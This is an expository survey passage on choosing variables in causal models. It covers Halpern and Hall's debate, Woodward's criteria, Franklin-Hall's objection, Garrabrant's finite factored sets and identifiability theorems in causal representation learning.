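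Hall calls the second verdict "plainly silly" and thinks that making causal claims relative to a model doesn't make it any less silly. Halpern agrees if the first model correctly describes the world, but argues that the second model can also be correct. Suppose officials want to record which party Betty and Edward prefer, with 1 standing for the Democrats. In one story, Alice asks Betty and David asks Edward. Alice's report (A) determines Betty's record (B), David's report (D) determines Edward's (E), and David's report has no effect on Betty's record. In the other story, nobody asks Betty. Xavier asks Carol, who knows only that Betty and Edward have the same preference (X = 1). When David reports that Edward prefers the Democrats, the officials infer that Betty does too, so it is quite reasonable to call David's report a cause of Betty's record.

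Halpern's reply is partly convincing, but the two stories describe different systems. If David had misreported Edward's preference, Betty's record would have been wrong in Carol's story and right in Alice's. An experiment can therefore decide between A and X, because "David says something else" is a concrete action that anyone can recognize without first choosing a set of variables. With the particles, no such action favors either description without a further reason to treat that action as the basic kind of change. Hall's complaint therefore holds for a system that works as in Alice's story, but it doesn't show that A is the better variable whenever the equations can be written with it.

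### Grounds for preferring one set

Woodward proposes several criteria for choosing variables. It should be possible to set each variable independently of the others, and setting it should have an unambiguous effect, which rules out total cholesterol in a study of heart disease. Other things being equal, researchers should prefer variables that they can actually measure and manipulate, and that are statistically independent when they are causally unconnected. The same goes for variables that give graphs with few arrows and relationships that stay the same as circumstances change.

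The requirement of independent setting does not decide any of the cases above, because the mixtures Q₁ and Q₂ can take any pair of values, just as the positions can, and so can X and D. The requirement only rules out sets that contain both descriptions at once, such as P₁, P₂ and Q₁. Halpern and Hitchcock have a similar rule against logical ties between variables. In their example, one variable represents whether Martha says "hello" and another whether she says "hello" loudly. Setting the first to no and the second to yes is impossible, so the model contains an intervention that makes no sense.

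Woodward's other criteria do favor A over X in Hall's example:

- With A, the model has two arrows, from A to B and from D to E. With X it has three, because B then depends on both X and D.
- B follows A whatever D is. With X, the effect of D on B reverses: changing D from 0 to 1 raises B if X is 1 and lowers it if X is 0.
- Suppose that over many cases A is 1 70% of the time, D is 1 half the time, and the two are independent. X is then 1 in 70% of the cases where D is 1 but in only 30% of the cases where D is 0, so X and D are not independent. (If A were also 1 half the time, X and D would be independent too, and this criterion would not decide.)

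These criteria can also mislead. Suppose Carol's story is repeated with many pairs of people, where 70% of those in Betty's position and half of those in Edward's prefer the Democrats, independently of each other. The records would look exactly as they would in Alice's story. The same three considerations would again favor a variable for Betty's own preference over one for agreement, and a researcher who followed them would conclude that David's report has no effect on Betty's record, which is false in Carol's story. X and D are correlated there because Edward's preference influences both reports, making it an ordinary hidden common cause. Only the criterion of actual manipulation helps, because it would lead the researcher to try changing what David says.

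Halpern and Hitchcock offer further guidelines, though they do not expect these to single out one set of variables. A variable's values should be mutually exclusive. A variable that is 1 if Suzy's rock hits the bottle and 0 if Billy's does is a bad choice, since both rocks could hit, or neither. A variable also needs enough values to express what matters. If soldiers obey a major over a sergeant when their orders conflict, each officer's variable needs a value for "some other order" as well as "march" and "no order".

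Events at different times need separate variables. Suppose a careless camper will go camping in June unless there is a forest fire in May, and will start a fire if he goes. With one variable for "a fire at some time", he goes exactly when there is no fire, and there is a fire exactly when he goes, so the equations have no solution. Separate variables for May and June remove the contradiction. The same guideline removes the loop in the mixtures of S and T by giving each variable a specific time. But it gives no reason to go back to S and T, and X also meets all of these guidelines.

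Halpern has made some progress on his and Hitchcock's open problem about verdicts that alternate as a model grows. He shows that adding variables can switch a verdict between "cause" and "not a cause" infinitely often, even if every addition preserves the relations among the existing variables. If the definition considers only alternatives at least as normal as what actually happened, then under suitable assumptions an added variable can turn a cause into a non-cause, but no later addition can turn it back. This gives some protection to a verdict about Suzy and Billy, but it doesn't help with Hall's example, where the modeler replaces a variable instead of adding one.

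The test proposed by Casini and colleagues treats each observed variable as the result of independent random influences, called shocks, and uses data to check which variables share them. Suppose each particle drives its own detector, with some noise, and a researcher observes the two detectors and Q₁ but not the positions. The detectors are each correlated with Q₁ and independent of each other, but they become dependent among cases with the same value of Q₁. A standard search method would therefore identify both detectors as causes of Q₁. But a genuine common effect would normally have some noise of its own, whereas all of Q₁'s variation comes from shocks it shares with the detectors. The test therefore correctly classifies Q₁ as an ill-defined variable.

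The test cannot be used to choose between the positions and the pair Q₁ and Q₂. Casini and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that no two aggregate variables share ingredients, but Q₁ and Q₂ are both made from the same two positions. The usual technique for finding the shocks also needs data that are not normally distributed, and the positions of Spirtes's particles are normally distributed. If the positions had some other distribution, the technique could recover them from Q₁ and Q₂, up to order and scale. The test also does not apply to Hall's example, because B copies A with no noise of its own.

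### Franklin-Hall's objection

Under interventionism, the view of causation that Woodward defends, X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y in some circumstances. Almost anything with at least two values can serve as X. Franklin-Hall (2016) argues in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* that interventionism therefore cannot explain why scientists prefer some descriptions to others.

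Franklin-Hall's main example is a pigeon that has learned to peck at red targets. When it pecks at a scarlet target, "the target was red" seems a better explanation than "the target was scarlet". Woodward explains this by proportionality, the requirement that the values of the cause match those of the effect one to one. A variable with the values "scarlet" and "not scarlet" fails because the pigeon also pecks at crimson, which is not scarlet. But Franklin-Hall proposes a variable with the values "scarlet" and "cyan". The pigeon pecks at scarlet and not at cyan, so this variable meets the requirement, and proportionality gives no reason to prefer red.

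An interventionist could add that a variable's values must cover every way the effect might occur or fail to occur. This requirement excludes the scarlet–cyan variable, but it also counts against the red–not-red variable. Suppose the pigeon would also peck if someone gave it food, tickled its chin or electrically stimulated its cerebellum. The best variable would then have the values "a red target, or food, or tickling, or stimulation" and "none of these", which no scientist would want in an explanation. Franklin-Hall argues that balancing coverage against the stability of the causal relationship does not solve the problem either, and concludes that interventionists need more substantive restrictions on variables. She thinks rival theories of explanation face the problem too. Some philosophers have tried to solve it by admitting only "natural" properties as causes.

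The restrictions discussed so far don't exclude her variables. Dong requires interventions to be well defined, but showing a pigeon a scarlet or cyan card is about as well defined as an intervention can be. Woodward's later work revises proportionality and adds a condition of irrelevance. Given that the target is red, the exact shade makes no difference to whether the pigeon pecks, so an explanation can leave the shade out. This is a good reason to prefer red to scarlet, but it doesn't prevent a further move to the long disjunction, because given that one of the four stimuli is present, it makes no difference which.

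Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, replies that interventionism already favors moderately abstract explanations, because they balance specificity and generality in the way that best serves the purpose interventionists assign to explanation. The pigeon example makes this plausible. Someone who wants to know how the pecking could have been prevented learns from "red" that a target of any other color would have worked. "Scarlet rather than cyan" mentions only one alternative, and the disjunction doesn't identify which of the four stimuli was responsible. *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality* agrees with Woodward that an account of causal reasoning should be useful to agents with goals, but disputes that proportionality is the right guide to how fine-grained variables should be.

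Blanchard's reply works for the pigeon example because the competing claims are all true. The pigeon pecked because the color was scarlet rather than cyan, and also because it was red rather than another color, so we only need to rank these claims by usefulness. In Hall's example, the two variable sets give opposite answers about whether B would still have been 1 if D had been 0. We can't use usefulness to choose between these answers until we specify what stays fixed when D changes.

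## Inferring causal order without a fixed list of variables

Statistical data can sometimes show which variables are causes and which are effects, so data might also help researchers choose between sets of variables. In *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant (2021) objects that the usual methods of causal discovery take a list of variables as given, and that much of what people credit to the statistics comes from that list. Garrabrant starts instead with a set of possible outcomes and a probability for each, and counts every function of the outcome as a variable.

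### The trouble with deterministic variables

When every function counts as a variable, many variables are deterministic functions of others, and standard methods handle such variables badly. The PC algorithm, a common search method, first links every pair of variables, then deletes the link between any two that are independent, either outright or given some of the others. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) shows how this fails when X causes Y, Y causes Z, and Y is a function of X.

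The cholesterol example has this form if only total cholesterol affects heart disease. X is then a person's combination of HDL and LDL, Y is the total, and Z is heart disease. The combination provides no further information about heart disease once the total is known, so the algorithm correctly deletes the link between them. It also deletes the link between the total and heart disease, because the combination determines the total, which therefore adds no information once the combination is known. The algorithm then finds no causes of heart disease, although the risk ranges from .1 to .8.

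Near-deterministic relations also occur in ordinary data. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) gives an example from Earth science, where measurements at neighboring grid points are almost copies of each other. *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (2021) reviews several search methods that allow for determinism, either by detecting deterministic relations with extra tests or by removing the redundant variables. These methods leave the direction of some arrows undetermined and assume there are no hidden common causes.

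### Partitions, factors and histories

Suppose someone observes two bits, so that the possible outcomes are 00, 01, 10 and 11. A partition divides the outcomes into non-overlapping parts. It amounts to a variable whose value says which part the outcome is in:

- X, the first bit, separates 00 and 01 from 10 and 11.
- Y, the second bit, separates 00 and 10 from 01 and 11.
- Z = X xor Y, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match, separates 01 and 10 from 00 and 11.

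A factorization is a set of partitions, each with at least two parts, such that choosing one part from each always leaves exactly one outcome. X and Y form a factorization, and so do X and Z. For example, if the first bit is 1 and the bits differ, the outcome must be 10. X, Y and Z together do not form one, because the bits cannot both be 0 and also differ. The partitions in a factorization are its factors, and a finite factored set is a finite set together with one of its factorizations. A set of four outcomes has four factorizations, and a set of twelve has more than 13 million.

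Factors act as independent sources of randomness, much like the noise terms in a structural causal model. A variable's history is the smallest set of factors that always determines its value. In the model of Joe's exam, the factors would be the three noise terms. Encouragement has the history {U_X}, homework has {U_X, U_H}, and the exam score has all three.

Two variables are orthogonal if their histories share no factors. A variable X is before a variable Y if Y's history contains all of X's history, and strictly before Y if Y's history also contains at least one other factor. Encouragement is therefore strictly before homework, which is strictly before the score.

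For the two bits, the histories depend on the factorization. The last row of the table has only one factor, W, which puts each outcome in its own part.

| Factors | History of X | History of Y | History of Z | Orthogonal pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y | {X} | {Y} | {X, Y} | X and Y |
| X, Z | {X} | {X, Z} | {Z} | X and Z |
| Y, Z | {Y, Z} | {Y} | {Z} | Y and Z |
| W | {W} | {W} | {W} | none |

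The first three rows recombine the same information, like the positions and mixtures of Spirtes's particles. Garrabrant uses independence to choose among them.

### Ordering two bits

Suppose that over many trials the outcomes have these probabilities:

| X | Y | Z | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | .01 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | .09 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | .81 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | .09 |

X is 0 in 1.2% (.01/.82) of the cases where Y is 0 and in half of the cases where Y is 1, so X and Y are dependent. A method that tests only these two variables for independence can't identify the causal relationship, because X could cause Y, Y could cause X, or something else could cause both.

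Garrabrant next shows that X is independent of Z. The bits match in 10% of cases both when X is 0 (.01/.10) and when X is 1 (.09/.90). Y and Z are not independent, since the bits match in 1.2% of the cases where Y is 0 and in half of those where Y is 1. Of the four factorizations, only the one with factors X and Z fits this pattern, and it puts X strictly before Y.

The real process might have more than four states, so Garrabrant considers every model that consists of a finite factored set and a function from its states to the four outcomes. The order is the same in all these models. H(X) denotes the history of X.

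1. X and Z are independent. If this is not a coincidence, they are orthogonal, so H(X) and H(Z) share no factor.
2. Y and Z together determine X, so every factor in H(X) is in H(Y) or H(Z). By step 1 it can't be in H(Z). H(Y) therefore contains all of H(X).
3. X and Y together determine Z, so by the same reasoning H(Y) contains all of H(Z).
4. Z varies, so H(Z) contains at least one factor. That factor is in H(Y) but not in H(X), which makes X strictly before Y.

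These numbers could come from a device that inverts a bit, where X is the input, Y is the output, and Z = 0 means the device failed. The input would be 1 in 90% of cases, and the device would fail 10% of the time, whatever the input.

Garrabrant also gives an example in which conditional independencies determine the order of three bits. The model has 12 states for 8 outcomes, because one factor decides whether the third bit is 0, is 1 or copies the second bit, and the outcome isn't always enough to tell which of these happened.

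Other methods can also order the two bits. If a researcher thinks to add Z to the list, standard discovery will make Y a common effect of X and Z, because X and Z are independent and each is associated with Y. *Causal Inference on Discrete Data using Additive Noise Models* (2009) looks for an equation in which the effect is a function of the cause plus noise that is independent of the cause. *Identifiability of an Integer Modular Acyclic Additive Noise Model* (2014) does the same with addition that wraps around, which for two values is xor. Here Y = X xor Z fits, with Z as the noise, and no such equation fits in the other direction. *Causal inference via algebraic geometry* (2015) lists this structure and gives a test for it, which the two bits pass because .01 × .81 = .09 × .09. Garrabrant's contribution is a theory in which nobody has to think of Z or assume a form for the equation.

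Garrabrant takes the result to be about concepts as well as time. Suppose a symbol is 0 or 1 and, independently, blue or green. One could instead describe it by its number and whether it is "grue" (a green 0 or a blue 1). Under the theory, number and color come strictly before grueness, provided that the probabilities contain no coincidences, so color is the more basic concept. Garrabrant told Filan (2021), in *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, that this could help people work out what an AI system is optimizing for. Filan objected that finding good concepts is related to, but different from, finding the concepts a system uses. Garrabrant answered that the individual neurons of a trained network might be grue-like combinations of more natural variables.

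### From independence to structure

The step from independence to orthogonality depends on what Garrabrant calls the fundamental theorem. It concerns conditional orthogonality, which requires a history that takes account of what someone already knows. The history of a variable given an event E is the smallest set of factors that meets two conditions:

- Within E, the values of these factors determine the variable.
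- Taking the values of these factors from one outcome in E, and the values of all other factors from another outcome in E, always gives an outcome in E.

X and Y are orthogonal given Z if, for each value of Z, their histories given that value share no factor. The theorem states that this is true exactly when

P(x, z) · P(y, z) = P(x, y, z) · P(z)

for all values x, y and z, in every probability distribution that makes the factors independent. In other words, X and Y are independent given Z in all such distributions.

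The inverter shows why the second condition is needed. The factors are the input X and the failure variable Z, which are orthogonal. If the output Y is 1, either the input was 0 and the device worked, or the input was 1 and it failed. Combining the input from the first case with the failure from the second gives an output of 0, which is outside the event Y = 1. The histories of X and Z given Y = 1 must therefore each include both factors, so X and Z are not orthogonal given Y. This is correct, because anyone who sees the input and output can tell whether the device failed.

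Causal graphs have a similar theorem, but when some variables are functions of others, generally no graph satisfies both the Markov and faithfulness assumptions. Factored space models, introduced in 2024 as an alternative to causal graphs, avoid this problem by making every variable a function of independent sources. Their counterpart to conditional orthogonality is structural independence, which holds exactly when the variables are statistically independent in every distribution that keeps the sources independent. The theorem about graphs is a special case of this result.

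In the cholesterol example, the sources are HDL, LDL and a noise term N for whatever else affects heart disease. If HDL and LDL affect heart disease only through their total, then heart disease depends only on N once the total is fixed, so it is structurally independent of HDL and LDL given the total. Given HDL and LDL, the total is constant and therefore independent of everything. These two independencies caused the PC algorithm's error. But the total still has the history {HDL, LDL}, and heart disease has {HDL, LDL, N}, so the total comes strictly before heart disease, which is the correct order. The model contains both the detailed variables and the merged one, and the researcher doesn't have to decide which of them has the arrow to heart disease.

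Garrabrant hopes that mixing levels of detail in this way will remove some apparent causal loops. A chess player chooses a move based partly on the result they expect, and the move then affects the actual result. If one variable stands for both the expected and the actual result, the graph has a loop. If the expectation is instead a coarser version of the result, it can come before the move and the full result can come after, because a coarse variable is never later than a finer version of itself. Filan objected that expectations can be wrong, so they are not strictly functions of what happens. Garrabrant answered that determinism is still useful in high-level models, where one calculator can stand in for another.

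The original theorem covers only finite sets. In an endless series of coin flips, whether all the flips are heads and whether all are tails both depend on every flip, so they should not be orthogonal. Yet they are independent in every distribution with independent flips, because at least one of them has probability zero. A follow-up, *countable factored spaces*, proposes a way to allow infinitely many factors. Mayer (2024), in *A Theory of Structural Independence*, works with general probability spaces and characterizes all the independencies that follow from the independence of the sources. Mayer handles cases like the coin flips by considering only distributions that assign probability zero to every event that has probability zero under a given reference distribution.

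### Exact independence and coincidence

The theorem is about all distributions on a factored set, but a researcher has data from only one. Inferring orthogonality from an observed independence therefore requires assuming that the independence is not a coincidence, which is similar to assuming faithfulness.

A process that chooses Y first can produce the same four probabilities. It makes Y equal to 1 with probability .18. If Y is 1, it chooses X by a fair coin flip. If Y is 0, it makes X equal to 1 with probability 81/82. Y then causes X, contrary to the theory. The theory excludes this process because X and Z are independent in it only by coincidence. With the other two probabilities unchanged, X and Z are independent only if the probability that X is 1 when Y is 0 is exactly 81/82 or 1/82. If it were .98, the bits would match in 15% of the cases where X is 0 and in 10% of those where X is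 1. With 1,000 trials, a standard test at the 5% level would fail to detect that difference about two times in three. Garrabrant told Filan that this kind of inference makes most sense for trials that someone can repeat an enormous number of times.

Even if X is chosen first, the independence of X and Z may require a coincidence. Suppose Y is 1 with one probability when X is 0 and another when X is 1. X and Z are independent only if those two probabilities add up to 1, as .9 and .1 do here. If both could take any value, the independence would be equally surprising whichever bit came first. The argument for putting X first is strong only if it's plausible that a single mechanism determines whether the bits differ, regardless of X, as with the inverter.

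Some coincidences come from how people define variables. Suppose a school records only whether each pupil's homework and exam score are above the median. Half the pupils are above it on each measure, so each variable is automatically independent of whether the two agree, however strongly homework affects scores. The proof above would then place homework strictly before the score and the score strictly before homework, so no factored set fits the data. Garrabrant points out the same problem when four outcomes are equally likely. He suggested to Filan that adding symmetries to the theory might help, but did not know whether the fundamental theorem would still hold.

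Even with perfect data about independence, inferring causal order may be hard to automate. When Garrabrant wrote, no one knew whether any algorithm could always decide if a particular order follows from a list of orthogonality facts.

### Order without interventions

"Before" has a weaker meaning here than "causes". Suppose one clerk adds up the sales of three shops and another adds up the sales of those three and seven more. If the shops' sales are independent, the first total is strictly before the second, because it depends on only some of the basic facts that determine the second. This holds even if the second clerk finishes a day earlier and the two never speak.

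The theory also has no direct equivalent of an intervention such as do(Y = 1). An engineer can override the inverter's output without changing its input. But in the factored set, Y is just a function of X and Z, so changing Y means changing X or Z. Garrabrant calls a variable counterfactable if its value determines every factor in its history. X is counterfactable, but Y is not, because Y = 1 could mean an input of 0 and no failure or an input of 1 and a failure. Setting Y is therefore ambiguous. Garrabrant allows it when the history of Y influences the effect of interest only through Y. For example, total cholesterol can be set if heart disease depends only on the total, not on the separate levels of HDL and LDL. The forum index *finite factored sets* lists a March 2022 question from Chris van Merwijk about what the equivalent of the "do" operator would be.

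Halpern's two stories about Betty and Edward show that the theory can miss a causal difference. In the first, Alice asks Betty which party she prefers. In the second, officials infer Betty's preference from David's report about Edward and Carol's information that the two agree. Suppose 70% of people in Betty's position and 60% of those in Edward's prefer the Democrats, independently, and David never makes a mistake. If the outcomes are the pairs of recorded preferences, the two records are orthogonal in both stories. Garrabrant told Filan that when two variables are orthogonal, we should expect changing one not to affect the other. But in the second story, a false report from David would change both records.

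The verdict changes if David occasionally makes random mistakes, because his mistakes are then an extra factor in the history of both records, so the records are no longer orthogonal. The error-free case is difficult because David's report and Edward's preference always have the same value. Garrabrant holds that nothing about a variable is real beyond the information it carries, so if two variables are exact copies, it makes no sense to ask which of them a third depends on. However, an official deciding whether to trust David needs to ask that question. The theory can distinguish the report from the preference only if the two sometimes differ and whoever defines the outcomes has recorded both.

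## Recovering causal variables from data

In Garrabrant's theory, every function of the outcomes is a variable, but a video consists of millions of pixel values, and nobody can try every function of them. Causal representation learning is a branch of machine learning that looks for causal variables in such data. Its researchers assume that a few latent variables, which are not directly observed, influence one another and together produce the data. They try to prove under what conditions the data determine these variables, and build methods to recover them.

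### Latent variables and mixing functions

A list of latent variables Z produces the observations X = f(Z), where f is called the mixing function. *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) uses pictures of two balls in a box as an example. The latent variables are the balls' coordinates, one ball's position influences the other's, and f maps the coordinates to a picture. The learning algorithm is given only the pictures, without f or the causal graph. It searches for an encoder, a function that takes a picture and returns the coordinates. Nearly all the theorems assume that different values of Z give different observations, since otherwise some information about Z would be lost.

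Some ambiguity is unavoidable and mostly harmless. A learner can't tell from pictures which coordinate comes first, whether to measure height in centimeters or inches, or whether to measure it from the top or the bottom of the box. So it can at best identify the variables up to relabelling and rescaling. When f can be any smooth function, "rescaling" includes applying any invertible function to a single variable, such as cubing it.

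### Why one dataset is not enough

If f can be any smooth invertible function, the learner cannot recover the latent variables from pictures drawn independently from one unchanging setting. This is true even if the learner has unlimited pictures and knows that the latent variables are independent.

Two independent latent variables, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, form a round cloud when their values are plotted as points. Rotating each point around the center by an angle that depends on its distance from the center leaves the cloud's distribution unchanged. The two new coordinates are therefore also independent and normal, but each mixes both of the original variables. A learner that uses the new coordinates can undo the rotation inside f and produce the same pictures, so no amount of data from this setting can favor one pair over the other.

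Recovering independent variables from such mixtures is called nonlinear independent component analysis. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that the problem has no unique solution without further assumptions. *Learning Causal Representations from General Environments* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2023) cites a 2019 paper by Locatello and colleagues for the same conclusion about machine learning methods that try to separate independent factors.

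Causal links between the latent variables add another ambiguity. In *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023) point out that the noise terms of a causal model determine all its variables. A learner can therefore treat the noise terms as the latent variables, move the causal equations into f, and end up with a graph that has no arrows. In an earlier example, replacing T with T − 3S removed the arrow from S to T in this way.

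### What the theorems require

Most of the theorems therefore use several datasets, called environments, which share the same f but differ in how the latent variables are distributed. These differences come from interventions. A perfect intervention, like a do intervention, cuts a variable off from its causes, but it may leave the variable random. An imperfect intervention changes how a variable depends on its causes without removing the dependence, as RNA interference does to genes.

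Each result relaxes some assumptions but relies on others. Ahuja and colleagues require f to be a polynomial but assume almost nothing about the latent variables. *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (Buchholz, Rajendran et al., 2023) allows any smooth f but requires the latent variables to be related by linear equations with normally distributed noise. Von Kügelgen and colleagues don't require a particular form for f or the equations, but they need two different perfect interventions on each variable when there are more than two variables. *Causal Component Analysis* (Liang, Kekić et al., 2023) assumes that the learner already knows the graph and which variable each intervention targets.

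In practice, an intervention may well affect several unknown variables at once. Jin and Syrgkanis allow this for linear models, and *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) allows it for general f. The survey *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) describes a 2026 result for models whose coefficients vary with an observed context. Other theorems recover only blocks, which are groups of latent variables that remain mixed with each other. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) gives the example of additive decoders, where f sums separate contributions from each block.

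| Result | Mixing function f | Latent variables | Environments | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahuja and colleagues | polynomial | almost any | one do intervention per variable | order, scale and zero point |
| Buchholz and colleagues | any smooth | linear, normal noise | one perfect intervention per variable | order and scale |
| Buchholz and colleagues | any smooth | linear, normal noise | one imperfect intervention per variable | all but which variables are ancestors of which, and f up to a linear map |
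| Von Kügelgen and colleagues | any smooth | any | two perfect interventions per variable (one each if there are only two variables) | order and rescaling |
| Liang and colleagues | any smooth | any, known graph | one perfect intervention per variable, known targets | rescaling |
| Liang and colleagues | any smooth | any, known graph | one imperfect intervention per variable, known targets | mixing with ancestors |
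| Jin and Syrgkanis | linear | linear, non-normal noise | at least as many varied environments as variables | order, mixing with some parents |
| Ng and colleagues | any smooth | nonlinear, added normal noise | many varied environments | order, mixing with some parents |
| 2026 result in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* | nonlinear | linear, normal noise | varied contexts, with a reference condition where causal influences vanish | order and scale |
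| Additive decoders | sum over blocks | blocks of variables | no interventions | order of blocks, any invertible change within a block |

A variable's "ancestors" are its direct and indirect causes, and its "parents" are its direct causes only. *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (2025) reports a result by Varıcı and colleagues for linear f, which shows that perfect interventions on several unknown variables at once still identify everything up to order and scale. If these interventions are imperfect, the recovered variables are still mixed with their ancestors.

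More general theorems can require many environments. Ng and colleagues' formula gives a minimum of 18 for three latent variables when two of them cause the third. For linear models, *Beyond identifiability* (2026) uses fewer environments than variables, since each environment can change several variables.

Most of the theorems also exclude certain coincidences by assumption, much as faithfulness does. Liang and colleagues give a counterexample in which the variables can't be recovered without such an assumption. It has two independent latent variables and an intervention on each, but the observational distribution and both interventional distributions are flat and identical within one square region. Twisting the points inside that region leaves all three distributions unchanged, so the learner can't rule out a representation that mixes the variables there.

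### How one of the proofs works

Ahuja and colleagues' proof for do interventions has two steps. The first shows that each learned variable is a weighted sum of the true ones plus a constant. The learner looks for an encoder and a polynomial decoder that together reproduce every picture. Suppose there is one latent variable z, and the function f that generates the pictures is a polynomial of degree 2. The decoder builds each picture from 1, ẑ and ẑ², where ẑ is the learned variable, and f builds the same picture from 1, z and z². Both ẑ and ẑ² must therefore be polynomials in z of degree at most 2. If ẑ had degree 2, then ẑ² would have degree 4, so ẑ must have degree 1. The same reasoning extends to several latent variables.

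The other step uses the intervention. In one dataset, someone has fixed the latent variable z₁ at an unknown value, so the learner requires one of its own variables, ẑₖ, to be constant throughout that dataset. By the first step,

ẑₖ = e·z₁ + (a weighted sum of the other latent variables) + b.

Both ẑₖ and z₁ are constant in this dataset, so the weighted sum of the other latent variables must be constant too. Those variables vary freely, so their weights must all be zero. This leaves ẑₖ = e·z₁ + b, which is z₁ up to scale and zero point.

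### When a variable is mixed with its parent

Several of the theorems leave a variable mixed with its parents, which can reverse a causal verdict. Suppose a learner sees photographs of plants from several greenhouses. Z₁ is the amount of sunlight a plant gets each day, in hours, and Z₂ is its height in centimeters. In one greenhouse,

Z₂ = 2·Z₁ + noise.

Suppose the learner recovers Z₁ correctly, but instead of Z₂ it recovers Z₂′ = Z₂ − 3·Z₁. Substituting the equation for Z₂ gives

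Z₂′ = −1·Z₁ + noise.

The effect of sunlight has changed from +2 to −1. Someone who mistakes Z₂′ for height will conclude that sunlight stunts plants. The mistake is easy to make because, among plants with equal sunlight, Z₂′ increases with height.

The photographs don't reveal the mistake, because the learned mixing function can add 3·Z₁ back before it draws the plant. Comparing greenhouses may not help either. If better soil in another greenhouse changes the equation to Z₂ = 5·Z₁ + noise, then Z₂′ = 2·Z₁ + noise there. In both descriptions, sunlight influences the other variable in both greenhouses, and the change of soil affects only one equation, raising its coefficient by 3. The learner can rule out Z₂ − 2·Z₁ and Z₂ − 5·Z₁, because each would remove the arrow in one greenhouse but not the other.

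A perfect intervention would distinguish Z₂ from Z₂′. If a gardener trims every plant to a random height, Z₂ no longer depends on sunlight, but Z₂′ becomes −3·Z₁ + noise, which depends on it. A learner who knows the intervention was perfect can therefore reject Z₂′.

Other variables in the graph can also help distinguish Z₂ from Z₂′. Suppose a scale records the weight of fruit from each plant, Y, and Y = 4·Z₂ + noise. In terms of Z₂′, this becomes Y = 4·Z₂′ + 12·Z₁ + noise. This adds an arrow from sunlight to fruit, whose coefficient would have to be exactly three times that of Z₂′ in every greenhouse. Jin and Syrgkanis's conditions rule out such a fixed ratio. But if sunlight also affects the fruit directly, that arrow already exists and the ratio need not be fixed. In general, a variable can be mixed only with its surrounding parents, which are parents that also directly cause each of its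 children. A variable without children can be mixed with all its parents.

Jin and Syrgkanis prove that this ambiguity is unavoidable with imperfect interventions, and it also appeared when they ran their algorithm on simulated data. The algorithm recovered the whole graph in about 80% of cases. In one case they examined in detail, its estimates of the variables with surrounding parents were close to a permitted mixture but much further from the true variables.

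### Which verdicts survive

Suppose that sunlight also has a direct effect on the fruit, by scorching it, so that Y = 4·Z₂ − 5·Z₁ + noise. In terms of Z₂′, this is Y = 4·Z₂′ + 7·Z₁ + noise. The direct effect of sunlight has changed from −5 to +7, but the total effect is still 3, because 4 × 2 − 5 and 4 × (−1) + 7 are both 3. Growers can use either equation to find out whether more sunlight would give them more fruit, but they need the first to decide whether to protect the fruit from scorching.

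| Verdict | After relabelling and rescaling | After mixing with surrounding parents |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight is a cause of height | survives | survives |
| Changing sunlight changes the weight of fruit | survives | survives |
| A given action left height unchanged | survives | can fail |
| Trimming makes height independent of sunlight | survives | can fail |
| Sunlight makes plants taller | survives once someone knows which end of the scale is "tall" | can fail |
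| An extra hour of sunlight adds 2 cm | fails | fails |

Von Kügelgen and colleagues also prove that the strengths of causal influences, suitably measured, stay the same when variables are relabelled or rescaled. Mixing variables with their parents doesn't preserve these strengths, because with the same noise, a coefficient of −1 is a weaker influence than a coefficient of 2.

The sign of an effect needs more care than the table suggests. Rescaling can reverse the sign by turning height into "shortness", but anyone can correct this by comparing photographs of a tall and a short plant. Mixing is harder to correct because rescaling Z₂′ cannot turn it back into height.

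If a theorem leaves variables mixed with all their ancestors, we can recover even less of the causal structure. With imperfect interventions, Buchholz and colleagues can determine that sunlight comes before fruit in the causal order, but not whether it affects fruit directly.

### Intervening on blocks

Theorems that recover only blocks of coordinates raise a similar question about interventions. Learned representations often spread one concept over several coordinates. For example, a sparse autoencoder re-expresses a neural network's activations as a large set of features, most of which are inactive at any moment, and it can split one concept among several features. Two models may then represent a concept with the same block but different coordinates inside it.

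Zaghw and colleagues study constructive abstractions in which each high-level concept summarizes one block of coordinates. They conclude that any invertible change within each block, followed by any reordering of the coordinates that keeps track of which block each belongs to, preserves all such abstractions. Every other invertible change of coordinates breaks at least one.

Their example of a change that breaks one uses two bits, X₁ and X₂, each its own block. They replace X₁ with Y₁, which is 1 if the bits differ, and keep X₂ as Y₂. This is much like the switch from A to "A and D agree" in Hall's example. Setting X₁ to 0 makes Y₁ equal to X₂, so in the new coordinates the action copies the current value of Y₂ into Y₁ instead of setting a variable to a fixed value. Y₁ alone also doesn't determine X₁.

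Some changes that mix blocks still preserve the concepts of interest. Suppose four bits are split into two blocks of two, and the only concept of interest in each block is whether its bits differ. Flipping both bits of the first block whenever the third bit is 1 mixes the blocks, but it doesn't change whether the first two bits differ.

This means that someone who steers a model by editing its features can rely on a stable meaning when setting a whole block, but not necessarily when setting one coordinate inside it. They also have to update the map from blocks to concepts whenever the representation changes. In a small synthetic experiment, Zaghw and colleagues transferred such edits between independently trained models, and the edits had approximately the same effects.

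### Whether the theorems settle the choice of variables

Eberhardt showed that recombining the variables of a linear model gives another linear model, so the form of the equations doesn't favor one set of variables. The theorems seem to overcome this problem, since many of them leave only the variables' labels and scales undetermined. Spirtes's particle example shows how they do this.

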